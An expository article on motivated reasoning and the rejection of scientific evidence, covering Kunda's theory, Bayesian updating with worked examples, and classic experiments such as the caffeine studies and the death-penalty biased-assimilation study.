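# Motivated reasoning and the rejection of scientific evidence

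## What motivated reasoning and science rejection mean

Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased by the desire to reach a particular conclusion. Since 1990 it has become a leading explanation of why people dismiss scientific findings on climate change, vaccines and health risks. For example, a woman who drinks six cups of coffee a day might read a newspaper report of a study linking caffeine to a serious disease. She notices that the researchers recruited only eighty people, all patients at one hospital, and decides that the study proves very little. Her husband, who never consumes caffeine, reads the same report and does not consider the sample size.

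Her objection is fair, because small samples from a single hospital can mislead. She may still be biased, because she might have accepted the result without questioning the sample size if the same eighty patients had shown that coffee protects against the disease. Any bias lies in the difference between those two reactions, so nobody can detect it by examining her objection alone.

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the idea its modern form in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She counted as a motive "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome" of a piece of reasoning. A directional goal is a wish to reach a particular conclusion, such as that coffee is safe. An accuracy goal is a wish to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is. Kunda's definition covers both, so a judge who tries hard to be fair is a motivated reasoner too. The political scientists Taber and Lodge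 wrote in 2006 that all reasoning is motivated. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, use the term in its usual, narrower sense, for cases in which a strong directional goal outweighs the wish to be accurate.

Both goals can be strong in the same person. If the coffee drinker has just learned that she has a weak heart, she needs the truth about caffeine more than before, and she may also be more eager to hear that coffee is harmless. Some researchers put the two goals at opposite ends of one scale, so that more of one means less of the other, but Hutmacher and colleagues treat them as separate, which fits her case better. They also leave open what she is protecting, which could be the pleasure of the next cup or her picture of herself as a coffee drinker.

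### Four things it is easily confused with

Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring what one already believes, even when the belief is unwelcome. A man whose father and grandfather died young of heart disease may feel sure that he will too, and read every twinge and borderline blood test as proof, though he would love to be wrong. The habit extends to ideas in which a person has no stake. According to *Motivated explanation* (2015), merely asking whether an explanation is true can lead people to look for reasons to believe it, and those who find good ones may not look hard for reasons against it. The coffee drinker is harder to classify than the man, since she both believes and hopes that coffee is harmless.

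Cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term from 1957, is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they have done. In a standard experiment, people freely agree to argue in public for a policy they oppose, and afterwards their opinion of the policy improves. Here the discomfort sets off motivated reasoning, because the speakers want to conclude that they have not been foolish. But a smoker troubled by the evidence on lung cancer can also relieve the discomfort by quitting, without changing any belief. Kunda conceded that one could redescribe every case in her review as dissonance, but she thought this hid the role of people's wishes.

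Motivated reasoning differs from lying because motivated reasoners believe what they say. A sales manager who knows from his firm's own tests that a product is toxic, but tells customers it is safe, is lying. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (2016), describes motivated reasoning as unconscious. Kunda held that people feel objective throughout, because they adopt a conclusion they want only when they can find reasons that would persuade a neutral observer. Jylhä, Stanley, Ojala and colleagues, in *Science Denial* (2023), point out that some people deny a finding to show political support, regardless of the facts. On a questionnaire, their answers look the same as a sincere denier's.

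Plain ignorance involves no reasoning about the evidence. Another heavy coffee drinker thinks coffee is harmless only because he has never heard of the caffeine study. Older accounts explained science rejection mainly by ignorance. Rutjens and Hornsey (2025), in *The psychology of science rejection*, call these accounts deficit models. In these models, people reject science because they haven't encountered the information or can't process it. If a deficit model is right about someone, a clear explanation should change that person's mind.

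### How far evidence should move a belief

To call a reaction biased, one needs some idea of the unbiased reaction. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, which is easiest to use in the form of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express a person's prior belief, or how probable she thinks a claim is before she sees the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and measures the weight the evidence deserves. The posterior odds are the odds she should hold after seeing the evidence.

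Suppose the coffee drinker starts with odds of 1 to 4 that caffeine causes the disease, a probability of 20%. Suppose also that a study like the one in the newspaper would find a link 40 times in 100 if caffeine did cause the disease, and 5 times in 100 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 5, or 8. Multiplying 1/4 by 8 gives 2, so she should have changed her mind and put the odds at 2 to 1 in favour of the claim, a probability of about 67%.

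If her complaints about the sample lead her to treat the ratio as 2, her odds come out at 1 to 2, or a probability of about 33%. She has moved in the right direction but still thinks caffeine is probably not to blame. Another reader might start at 1 to 40, perhaps because he has seen a dozen such scares prove false. He gives the study its full weight of 8, arrives at 1 to 5, and ends up more doubtful than she is. He rejects the finding even though he weighed the study without bias.

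Bayes' rule also helps distinguish motivated reasoning from confirmation bias more sharply. The likelihood ratio should depend on the quality of the evidence. In confirmation bias, as the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* explains, a person sets the ratio according to how well the evidence agrees with her prior belief. In motivated reasoning, she sets it according to what she wishes to believe. Bayes' rule alone rules out neither, because it tells her to multiply her prior odds by the likelihood ratio but not how to arrive at either number.

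Judging evidence by what one already believes is sometimes sensible, which complicates nearly all the research on this subject. If a bathroom scale shows a loss of twenty kilos overnight, it is probably broken. *Reasoning about climate change* (2023) argues that when people are unsure how reliable a source of scientific claims is, they can reasonably think less of it if its message contradicts much of what they know. Researchers therefore can't treat a harsh verdict on unwelcome evidence as proof of motivated reasoning unless they also account for what the person believed beforehand.

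A wish could affect the result in three ways. The simplest is by influencing what a person reads. Imagine two equally good and independent studies, one with a likelihood ratio of 8 and the other, more reassuring, with a ratio of 1/8. A person who starts at odds of 1 to 4 and reads both ends at 1 to 4, while a person who starts at the same odds and reads only the reassuring one ends at 1 to 32, even with correct arithmetic. Memory could have a similar effect if people forget unwelcome results sooner than welcome ones. A wish could also affect how much weight a person gives a study after reading it, as in the coffee drinker's complaint about the sample.

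Hutmacher and colleagues reviewed the evidence on all of these. On average, people are better at remembering information they agree with, but the effect is small and varies widely between studies. They also prefer to read things they agree with, though this varies a lot too. Both results are hard to interpret because a committed person may study the other side's case closely to rebut it, and that would also be motivated. The weighing of evidence is the clearest and most studied case. Some psychologists would add the final step, claiming that people revise their beliefs more readily after good news than after bad, but critics reply that the pattern may be an artefact of how the experiments work.

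### What people call science denial

Rutjens, van der Lee and Sutton (2026), in *What's next for the psychology of science rejection?*, define science rejection as the unwarranted dismissal of well-established scientific knowledge, distrust of science as an institution, or both. This definition combines two different attitudes, and calling dismissal "unwarranted" judges a person's reasons before anyone has examined them. A safer definition is not accepting a well-supported finding after encountering it, for whatever reason, because this leaves the reason open to investigation.

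Even so, the everyday label "science denial" covers much more, and the philosopher Contessa (2025), in a book also called *Science Denial*, finds it highly ambiguous. For example, it could describe any of four parents whose children have not had the measles vaccine. One mother has never come across the research on the vaccine's safety. A father has read about the research and doubts it. Another father distrusts the health ministry, which he thinks would hide bad results, but he may have no view on any particular study. A fourth parent accepts that the vaccine is safe but objects to a law that makes it compulsory. The label could also describe a campaign group that prints leaflets telling all four that the scientists are lying.

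Research does not always distinguish between these people. To show that rejection is real, Rutjens and colleagues cite a survey in which 87% of American biomedical scientists, but only 68% of the public, agreed that childhood vaccines should be required. That question is about policy, so the fourth parent would be among the 32% who did not agree, despite accepting every finding about the vaccine. In the same article, however, Rutjens and colleagues urge researchers to say whether they are measuring views of a finding, of scientists, of institutions or of the scientific method, and note that psychologists have hardly studied science as a basis for policy.

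Jylhä and colleagues distinguish denial from scepticism, which they define as careful scrutiny of evidence before accepting it. They use the word denial only where the evidence is well established. They also place denial on a continuum and avoid sorting people into denialists and everyone else, partly because a layperson may sincerely believe that scientists are still debating a question they settled long ago.

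Denialism is sustained public argument against a scientific consensus by methods that imitate scientific debate. Diethelm and McKee (2009), in *Denialism*, took the concept from the Hoofnagle brothers, a lawyer and a physiologist, and listed five marks by which public health scientists could recognise it:

1. Denialists allege a conspiracy. If nearly all scientists agree, that is because they are plotting together, and peer review is how the plotters silence dissent.
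2. They rely on fake experts, people who pose as authorities while contradicting established knowledge, and they attack the reputations of the real ones. In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute drew up a plan to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views on climate.
3. They select their evidence. Campaigners against the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine made great use of a paper on 12 children that suggested a possible link with autism, although 10 of its 13 authors later retracted the suggestion.
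4. They demand what research cannot deliver. In the early 1990s the tobacco company Philip Morris promoted a standard under which a doubling of the odds of disease would be too weak to count as evidence of a cause.
5. They misrepresent opponents and use logical fallacies. One example is the argument that passive smoking must cause either all the diseases on a list or none, so that doubt about breast cancer disposes of the case on lung cancer.

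A single mark of denialism proves little. Diethelm and McKee admit that conspiracies do occur, for example, and by denialism they mean the concerted use of several of these methods against an overwhelming consensus. The marks describe how someone argues, which is little evidence of what that person believes or wants. Diethelm and McKee suggest that denialists are motivated by greed, ideology or faith, or eccentricity. A denialist who does it for money may not believe his own case, which would make him a liar in the sense given above, while the people he convinces may only want to know the truth.

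### The motives proposed, and the claim to test

For ordinary people who reject a finding, the best-known list of motives comes from the psychologist Matthew Hornsey. He treats a stated opinion, such as "vaccines are dangerous", as a surface attitude that grows from something deeper, which he calls an attitude root. Hornsey (2020), in *Why Facts Are Not Enough*, names six:

- ideologies, as when a believer in free markets doubts a climate finding that seems to call for regulation;
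- vested interests, as when a smoker doubts the evidence on smoking;
- conspiracist worldviews, in which powerful groups routinely deceive the public;
- fears and phobias, such as a dread of needles;
- the expression of a personal identity, for instance as a free thinker who does not follow the herd;
- social-identity needs, such as the need to stay in step with a group one values.

The number of roots is not fixed at six. *Difficulties faced by physicians from four European countries in rebutting antivaccination arguments* describes a review in which Fasce and colleagues examined more than 2,000 arguments against vaccination and found 11 roots for that subject alone. Hutmacher and colleagues also worry that a root can predict the opinions of a group but fail to predict those of its individual members; plenty of conservatives, for example, favour strong climate policy.

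It is also doubtful whether everything on the list is a motive. A smoker has something to gain from believing that cigarettes are harmless. Someone who thinks that governments and drug companies constantly deceive the public may gain nothing from that belief and may wish it were false. The belief could still lead him to give official evidence less weight, whether or not he wants that evidence to be wrong. Finding a root beneath an opinion therefore does not show whether motivated reasoning produced it.

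The claim that motivated reasoning explains science rejection has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, motives play some part, so at least some people would accept a finding they now reject if they had no stake in its being false. Hutmacher and colleagues hold a view of this kind, since they think it plausible that wishes and prior beliefs both contribute to biased judgements. In the strong form, motives are the main driver. *Motivated Rejection of Science* (Lewandowsky and Oberauer, 2016) states that rejection is "mostly driven by motivated cognition", and explains that people tend to reject findings that threaten their core beliefs or worldview. But a finding that threatens a core belief also contradicts a prior belief, so this explanation does not separate the effect of motives from that of prior beliefs.

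In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2019) argued that the evidence on climate opinion fits equally well with motivated reasoning and with citizens who are trying to be accurate but differ over which evidence is credible. Researchers call this observational equivalence, meaning that two explanations, here wishes and prior beliefs, predict the same data. Establishing even the weak form requires finding cases where the two explanations predict different results. The strong form also requires measurements showing that wishes account for more of the rejection than prior beliefs, distrust and lack of knowledge do.

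## Kunda's 1990 theory of how wishes affect reasoning

Psychologists debated how wishes and prior beliefs affect reasoning long before anyone raised the question about climate opinion. Early researchers assumed that people believe flattering things because they want to. Their standard evidence was that people who do well on a test of an ability they value tend to say they are good at it, while those who do badly tend to say they were unlucky.

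In the 1970s critics such as Miller and Ross replied that prior beliefs could explain all of this. Suppose a student has passed nine of her last ten maths tests and then fails one. She can sensibly guess that it was bad luck, because she rarely fails, and she might say the same about a classmate with the same record. The critics also argued that their explanation was simpler, since psychologists already knew that expectations shape judgement and had no separate evidence that wishes do. By the early 1980s some theorists thought that studies of this kind could never settle the matter. Molden and Higgins, in *Motivated Thinking*, describe the result as an uneasy armistice, in which the public quarrel ended but the disagreement remained unresolved.

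Kunda thought the dispute had lasted so long partly because researchers had neglected how a wish could change a judgement. Her answer borrowed a good deal from the critics. She proposed that wishes work through ordinary memory and inference, by influencing which beliefs and rules a person uses.

### From wish to conclusion

A man who has just started a law degree may want to believe that he will do well. He can't simply decide to believe it, so he searches his memory for support, and his school prizes come to mind more readily than the exams he failed. He also looks for general rules that would help, and remembers hearing that persistence matters more than quickness. Since he is persistent, he can combine the memories and the rule into a new theory that people like him are suited to the law. If the case seems good enough to convince a dispassionate observer, he concludes that he will do well.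 If he has failed every exam for three years and can find no evidence to the contrary, he has to accept that he will probably struggle.

Kunda used Pyszczynski and Greenberg's phrase "illusion of objectivity" for what the student experiences. Everything in his argument may be true, and he has checked that the conclusion follows. But he doesn't notice that his wish influenced which facts he thought of. If he had wanted an excuse to leave, he might have thought of the failed exams first and built the opposite argument just as easily. He won't discover this by introspection, though he may quickly notice it in a fellow student. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that people generally see others as more prone to bias than themselves.

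The need for a justification also limits how much a wish can change a person's beliefs, as experiments on cognitive dissonance show. In one experiment, people who had endorsed a law restricting free speech opposed it less than a comparison group did, but they still opposed it. In Festinger and Carlsmith's classic 1959 study, participants told someone that a boring task was "very enjoyable" and exciting. Afterwards they rated it 1.35 on a scale that ran up to 5. If people could believe whatever suited them, both groups should have changed their attitudes much more.

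Kunda suggested that arousal, the bodily agitation that comes with worry or excitement, helps start the search. Participants in dissonance experiments who have taken a tranquilliser do not change their attitudes. Those who blame their agitation on something else, such as a pill, change them less. She suggested that arousal works like a red warning light. People who notice it infer that they are worried about something, such as having just made fools of themselves, and then look for reasons why the worry might be unfounded.

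An experiment by Gollwitzer, Earle and Stephan (1982), described by Molden and Higgins, shows why this matters for the dispute with the critics. Participants took an intelligence test, pedalled hard on an exercise bicycle, and learned their result one, five or nine minutes after they stopped. After one minute, they were still agitated but knew the exercise was the cause. After nine minutes, they had calmed down. After five minutes, they were still agitated but no longer connected it with the exercise, so they took it for a reaction to the result. The five-minute group strongly credited ability for success and blamed luck for failure, while the other two groups did so only slightly. A few minutes' delay gives participants no new reason to expect success, so expectations alone do not easily explain the difference.

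The warning-light idea has weaker support. Kunda reasoned that other signs of worry should work as well as arousal, since a person who has just received a fatal diagnosis does not need a racing heart to know he is afraid. She found only one study that tested this. An accomplice of the experimenter said he was nervous about giving a speech against his own views, which hinted to participants that they might be nervous too. The remark increased attitude change among people who were expecting electric shocks and would otherwise have blamed their agitation on the shocks. The results for people who expected no shocks were hard to interpret.

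### Memories and quiz partners

The best evidence for a biased search of memory came from Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990). Their participants read made-up articles reporting either that introverts do better in their studies and careers or that extraverts do. They then recalled events from their own lives that showed how introverted or extraverted they were. Those who had read that introverts do better were more likely to start with an introverted memory, and they listed more introverted memories. In a companion study, participants who had read the pro-introversion articles also produced introverted memories faster and extraverted ones more slowly.

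The limits appeared again when the researchers identified extraverts and introverts beforehand. Both groups described themselves as more extraverted after reading that extraversion is beneficial, but the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did, whichever article they had read.

Critics could reply that a student who already expects to succeed, and who learns that introverts succeed, has some reason to think she may be more introverted than she had supposed. She could then search for memories of introverted behavior without being prompted by a wish.

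That reply doesn't work against a study by Klein and Kunda (1989). Participants expected to play a history quiz and first saw a sample of another player's answers, all of them correct. Those who expected him to be their partner rated his knowledge of history more highly than those who expected him to be their opponent. His role was no evidence of how much history he knew, and the experimenters had assigned the roles at random, so the two groups differed in what they wanted to be true but had no reason to differ in what they already believed.

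The participants' other answers show how they justified the verdict. Compared with those who expected a partner, participants facing an opponent thought that the average student would do better on such questions and that luck counted for more. Both beliefs make a perfect score less impressive. The participants facing an opponent still rated him above average, because they could not ignore his perfect score.

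If people need information to justify believing what they wish, a wish should have little effect when they have almost no information. Berscheid and colleagues (1976) had participants watch a taped discussion among three people, and participants liked best the person they expected to date. Omoto and Borgida (1988) gave White men only a few uninformative facts about a White woman, such as the foods and colours she preferred. Men who expected to date her rated her no more favourably than men who expected only a brief meeting. Kunda took the difference between these results as support for her theory, although the two studies may have differed in other ways.

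### The cab problem

Wishes may also affect which rule of inference a person applies. The cab problem, devised by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, shows how much that choice can matter. In the version in *Judgment Heuristics and Biases*, a cab causes a hit-and-run accident in a city where the Green company runs 85% of the cabs and the Blue company runs the other 15%. A witness says the cab was Blue, and when the court tests him under similar conditions, he names the right colour 80% of the time.

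People typically attend to the witness and ignore the base rate, which is the proportion of cabs that are Blue, so they answer 80%. Under Bayes' rule, the probability is about 41%. The prior odds that the cab was Blue are 15 to 85. The witness says "Blue" 80% of the time when the cab is Blue and 20% of the time when it is Green, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and the posterior odds are 60 to 85. It may be easier to picture 100 cabs passing the witness. He correctly calls 12 of the 15 Blue cabs Blue and wrongly calls 17 of the 85 Green cabs Blue, so only 12 of the 29 cabs he calls Blue are Blue.

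Ginossar and Trope (1987) used a version in which the witness says that the cab was Green, and asked some participants to answer as though they were the Green company's lawyer. A lawyer in that position wants a low probability. If the witness is again right 80% of the time, the rule that gives the lower answer depends on how common Green cabs are:

| Green's share of the cabs | Probability the cab was Green, ignoring the base rate | Probability the cab was Green, using the base rate |
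|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80% | 41% |
| 85% | 80% | 96% |

Participants in the lawyer's role did use the base rate, and they gave much lower estimates when Green cabs were rare. This could mean that they searched for a convenient rule, but Kunda pointed out that the role might simply have made them think harder. Someone who searches only for helpful rules would use the base rate in the first row of the table and ignore it in the second, answering 41% and 80%. Someone who thinks hard and without bias would use it in both, answering 41% and 96%. Both would give a much lower figure when Green cabs are rare, so the finding doesn't show which explanation is right.

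Using this study as evidence is odd in two further ways. The participants were playing a part, and it is not obvious that any of them wished the Green company well. Also, the lawyer's answer in the first row is the correct one. A wish can improve people's reasoning when their usual habit is a poor one.

### Kunda's doubts about her own theory

Kunda was confident that wishes affect conclusions but much less confident about how. Most of the evidence for the biased search was indirect. Researchers saw that people moved only part of the way towards a welcome conclusion, and inferred that they had searched what they already knew selectively. But a person torn between wanting a new attitude and wanting to keep the old one would also move only part of the way. The memory experiments were more direct. People might have listed introverted memories merely to make a good impression, but that would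 not easily explain why they also recalled them faster. Kunda concluded that the case for this part of the theory was "by no means ironclad".

Kunda also worried that a wish might only prompt a question, such as "Am I extraverted?", which people then answer through their ordinary habit of looking for cases that fit an idea. Sanitioso asked some participants whether they were extraverted and others whether they were introverted, without giving either group a reason to prefer one answer. The first group recalled more extraverted behaviour and judged themselves more extraverted than the second. If motivated reasoning works this way, people search their memory in the same way whether they want a conclusion to be true or merely expect it to be, and researchers cannot tell from the search which of the two prompted it. Kunda thought that a wish might have a further effect, for instance by making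 people ask one question after another until they find a flaw, but the studies she reviewed could not settle the point.

Researchers usually create accuracy goals by making mistakes more consequential, for example by telling people that they will have to justify their judgements to others. This often helps. In a simulated murder trial run by Tetlock, participants who expected to justify their verdicts were less swayed by the order of the evidence, but only if they were told before reading it. These findings concern people with no stake in the answer. Kunda suspected that when someone also has a directional goal, caring about accuracy could make the bias worse, since more thought gives more chances to build a justification. In 1990 no one had seriously tested this. Hutmacher and colleagues cite later experiments in which payments for correct answers, or reminders to be accurate, somewhat reduced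 motivated reasoning, which counts against her suspicion as a general rule.

Despite these doubts, Kunda answered the critics' argument from simplicity by arguing that her own explanation was simpler. A single process, for which she now had independent evidence, could explain results from many kinds of study, whereas the critics needed a new and often unsupported assumption about prior beliefs for each one. Her argument is persuasive for quiz partners, because there is no reason to think that the two groups began with different beliefs. It is much less persuasive for vaccines or climate change, where the two sides clearly begin with different beliefs. Her best experiments therefore support the weak form of the claim about science rejection, that wishes can bias a judgement, but do not establish how much wishes matter when strong prior beliefs favour the same conclusion.

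### Later revisions

Psychologists since 1990 have mostly kept Kunda's outline and argued about the details. Hutmacher and colleagues sort their accounts into two kinds. Kunda's is a "quality of processing" account, in which a wish changes the kind of reasoning people do. For example, someone may compare a politician she dislikes with how politicians ought to behave, and one she likes with how other politicians actually behave. Both comparisons are legitimate, and they lead her to the verdicts she prefers.

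The psychologist Peter Ditto proposed a "quantity of processing" account, in which a wish changes how much people think. They accept welcome information quickly but examine unwelcome information until they find something wrong with it. Molden and Higgins report that in experiments by Ditto and his colleagues, people spent longer on unfavourable evidence and came up with more alternative explanations for it. When participants had to do another task at the same time, their verdicts were much less critical. This kind of rejection therefore takes effort, and a tired or distracted person may accept an unwelcome finding that she would otherwise have found fault with.

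On Ditto's account, the faults people find can be real, like the small sample the coffee drinker noticed. Hutmacher and colleagues think both accounts may be right, and that researchers do not yet have measures that can distinguish them. They suggest starting with more detailed records of what people think while they evaluate information.

The political scientists Taber and Lodge put more weight on feeling. In their account, the name of a politician or policy automatically triggers liking or dislike before any deliberate thought, and that feeling then influences which considerations come to mind. Molden and Higgins describe an experiment by Sinclair and Kunda (1999) in which an African American doctor praised or criticised participants. After praise, participants recognised words associated with doctors faster than usual and words associated with African Americans more slowly. After criticism,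 the pattern reversed. Recognising a word leaves little time for reasoning, so the result suggests that motives can act before deliberate thought.

Kappes and Sharot (2018), in *The automatic nature of motivated belief updating*, question whether people need to reason to discount bad news. When a driver dismisses evidence that her risk of an accident is higher than she thought, the usual explanation is that she has found an excuse, such as being a careful driver. If she needs no excuse, Kunda's central requirement, a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, does not apply to such cases.

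Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer (2023), in *Updating, Evidence Evaluation, and Operators*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that wishes can influence every part of evaluating evidence, including searching for it, deciding whether to accept it, framing the hypotheses, recalling relevant knowledge and reasoning about it. In their view, wishes cannot influence updating, the step in which a belief changes in response to the result of that evaluation. As part of their evidence, they challenge the reader to try believing that he has won the lottery. Similarly, anyone can choose to look for evidence that the Earth is flat, but nobody can choose to believe that it is.

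In terms of Bayes' rule, a wish can change the likelihood ratio a person assigns to the evidence, but it can't make her miscalculate when she combines that ratio with her prior odds. On this view, people who seem immune to facts have discounted them before updating. Sommer told Rutgers' *Study Examines What Drives Belief* that such people put a lot of effort into explaining evidence away and end up with no reason to update. This view is closer to Kunda's than it may seem, since she also held that people accept unwelcome evidence when they cannot refute it. It conflicts more directly with *Troubles with Bayesianism*, in which the philosopher Mandelbaum argues that updating itself serves a "psychological immune system" and does not follow Bayes' rule.

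Measuring beliefs before and after the evidence can't distinguish between them. The coffee drinker who moved from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 1 to 2 may have convinced herself that the likelihood ratio was 2 and then updated perfectly. Or she may have recognised that it was 8 and moved less than she should have. Researchers would have to measure separately how strong she thought the evidence was. *Cognitive Processes and Judgmental Strategies in Belief Updating* (2024) describes an attempt to separate the two steps with a simpler task, in which people see marbles drawn from one of two jars and judge which jar it was. The contents of the jars fix the correct ratio, and people probably don't care which jar it was. The task can therefore show how people update, but researchers would have to give them a stake in the answer to test whether a wish disturbs their updating.

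Researchers have also not settled which wishes affect reasoning. Hutmacher and colleagues lean towards the view that a threat to a person's self-image or identity drives most motivated reasoning. But Palminteri and colleagues found similar biases in abstract tasks where people learn by trial and error which choices are rewarded, and where their self-image is hardly involved. Palminteri and Lebreton leave open whether the same mechanism causes both kinds of bias.

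The search of memory has the weakest support of the steps in Kunda's theory. A meta-analysis published in 1999 found a small average advantage for agreeable information, and a 2022 study cited by Hutmacher and colleagues suggests that selective recall often plays no prominent part. These results don't directly contradict the introversion experiments, in which people drew on a lifetime of memories about themselves. Most people have far fewer memories about vaccine trials or ice cores, so when they reject a finding on one of these subjects, any bias is more likely to come from how they judge the evidence in front of them than from what they remember.

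## Laboratory experiments with unwelcome findings

Psychologists have mostly used two kinds of experiment to study how people judge the evidence they are shown. Some give people a finding that suggests their own health is at risk. Others give the same research to people who disagree, usually about a political question, and compare how they judge it. In both, people tend to rate unwelcome research more harshly, but it is harder to tell whether they do so because the research is unwelcome or because it contradicts what they already believed.

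### Findings that threaten the reader's health

The simplest approach is to compare people who have something to lose with people who do not. Kassarjian and Cohen reported in 1965 that the US Surgeon General's report on smoking was less persuasive to smokers than to nonsmokers. Smokers had reason to hope the report was wrong, but Kunda pointed out that they may also have thought smoking fairly safe before they read it, which alone could explain their doubts.

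In a 1987 study by Kunda, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Thagard and Kunda (1987) note in *Hot Cognition* that a rule such as "women who drink coffee get fibrocystic disease" is relevant only to someone who is female, drinks coffee and cares about being healthy. Fibrocystic disease causes lumps in the breast.

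Among men, caffeine consumption made no difference to how convincing they found the article. This is a useful comparison because men who drank a lot of coffee had presumably read the same reassuring things about caffeine over the years as women who did. If that reading led heavy coffee drinkers to doubt the article, the men should have doubted it too.

In another version of the study, the health risk was mild. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were no more sceptical of this version than other women. If they had simply found it implausible that caffeine harms women, they should have doubted this version too. Only people who stood to suffer seriously if the article was true were especially reluctant to believe it.

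These controls are good but incomplete. Kunda assumed that men and women had the same prior beliefs about caffeine. But a woman who has drunk six cups a day for ten years without falling ill has a little evidence about how caffeine affects women, which a man with the same habit lacks. She might also find a serious danger harder to believe than a mild one, because she would expect to have heard of it already. Still, a critic needs this fairly specific account to explain Kunda's results, whereas a general belief that coffee is safe was enough to explain the smoking results.

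Thagard and Kunda also inferred that only strong motives seem to bias people's conclusions. They built this into a computer program that simulates a person with goals and attributes, such as Sandra, who drinks coffee and wants to be healthy. The program checks whether a possible conclusion would affect her goals, and if the conclusion is unwelcome, it requires stronger evidence before accepting it. They admitted that nobody had yet shown directly that real people raise their standards in this way.

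In a 1989 experiment by Sherman and Kunda, participants read a detailed description of a study showing either that caffeine speeds up a serious disease or that it slows the disease down. The first result is bad news for people who consume a lot of caffeine, and the second for people who consume little. In both cases, the people who got bad news were less persuaded. They listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and gave lower ratings to particular features, such as its sample size, its reliance on patients' self-reports and the prestige of the institution behind it.

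Readers threatened by the finding still agreed with other readers about which parts of the study had stronger methods, but they gave those parts less credit. This fits Kunda's theory that people need a justification they can believe in for the conclusions they want. It also means that better evidence should persuade even people who dislike its conclusion, though less than it persuades others.

Participants who were told that caffeine was bad for their health remembered consuming less of it recently than those who were told it was good for them. Some may have been protecting themselves, since a person who remembers consuming little caffeine can accept the finding and conclude that it hardly applies to her.

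Caffeine was harmful in one version and beneficial in the other, so the results cannot reflect heavy coffee drinkers being more critical readers in general. But prior beliefs could still explain them. People may drink more coffee because they think it is harmless, or avoid it because they think it is harmful. Each group would then find the bad news surprising as well as unpleasant. The men in the earlier study helped address this problem because they had no stake in the result, but here both groups of readers had one.

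In *Motivated Skepticism: Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) studied how people respond to bad news. They told participants that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so those hoping for green got bad news. They took longer to accept the result than those who got good news, and they were more likely to repeat the test.

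Doubting an unwelcome test result could be sensible. In studies with a made-up enzyme deficiency, people told they had tested positive rated the test as less accurate than people told they had tested negative. Kunda objected that students generally expect to be healthier than average, so they have grounds for doubting a test that contradicts that expectation.

Doubting a bad result can be reasonable. Suppose that 50 people in 1,000 have the deficiency and that the strip gives the right answer 90% of the time. It will correctly identify 45 of the 50, but it will also wrongly diagnose 95 of the 950 healthy people. Only 45 of the 140 bad results, or about 32%, are correct, compared with 855 of the 860 good results, or more than 99%. Even a person with no preference about the result should therefore be more willing to repeat a bad test than a good one. The experiment shows that people examine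 bad news more carefully, as Ditto's account of motivated reasoning predicts, but it doesn't show how much of the extra care comes from wanting to be healthy.

### The death-penalty experiment

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) describes the best-known experiment on readers with opposing views. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and invited 48 with strong, consistent views to take part, half of them supporters and half opponents.

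The researchers invented two studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, and each student read about both. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The other compared neighbouring states, one with the death penalty and one without. For every student, one study found that the death penalty deters murder and the other found that it does not.

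The researchers also varied which study found deterrence. For half the students it was the before-and-after study, and for the rest it was the comparison of neighbouring states. Otherwise, supporters might have preferred the study that found deterrence simply because they trusted its method more.

The students dealt with one study at a time, in four steps:

1. They read a card giving only the study's result and rated how far it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8.
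2. They read a fuller account of the method, with criticisms of it.
3. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, and wrote an explanation.
4. They rated the change in their views again.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment online with 50 supporters and 68 opponents. The average ratings in the two versions were as follows:

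| Rating | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Quality of the study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Persuasiveness of the study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Persuasiveness of the study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

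In every comparison, each side preferred the study that agreed with it. This is biased assimilation, the tendency to rate the same kind of evidence as stronger when it supports one's view. According to Lord and colleagues, people tend to accept supporting evidence at face value and examine opposing evidence critically. The supporters in the table fit that description better than the opponents, who in 1979 rated even the study on their own side close to zero.

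The students raised respectable objections to the study they disliked, complaining that its sample was too small, that its states had not been chosen at random, or that it had not controlled for something important. But because of the swap, students on the other side criticised the same methods just as readily when the results were reversed.

The students' reports also showed attitude polarisation, in which people with opposing views move further apart after seeing the same evidence. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. Supporters said that even reading the study that found no deterrence had made them slightly more in favour.

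Summaries of the experiment often omit that the experimenters supplied the criticisms. In the materials that Guess and Coppock used, for example, critics complain that a different ten pairs of neighbouring states might have given the opposite result, and the study's researchers reply that they tried another ten pairs and found much the same thing. Students could therefore repeat the complaint or the reply, depending on whether they wanted to dismiss the study or keep it. The experiment shows that people use criticisms selectively, but not that they would have thought of them on their own. Sherman and Kunda's participants are better evidence on that point, because they received no list of criticisms.

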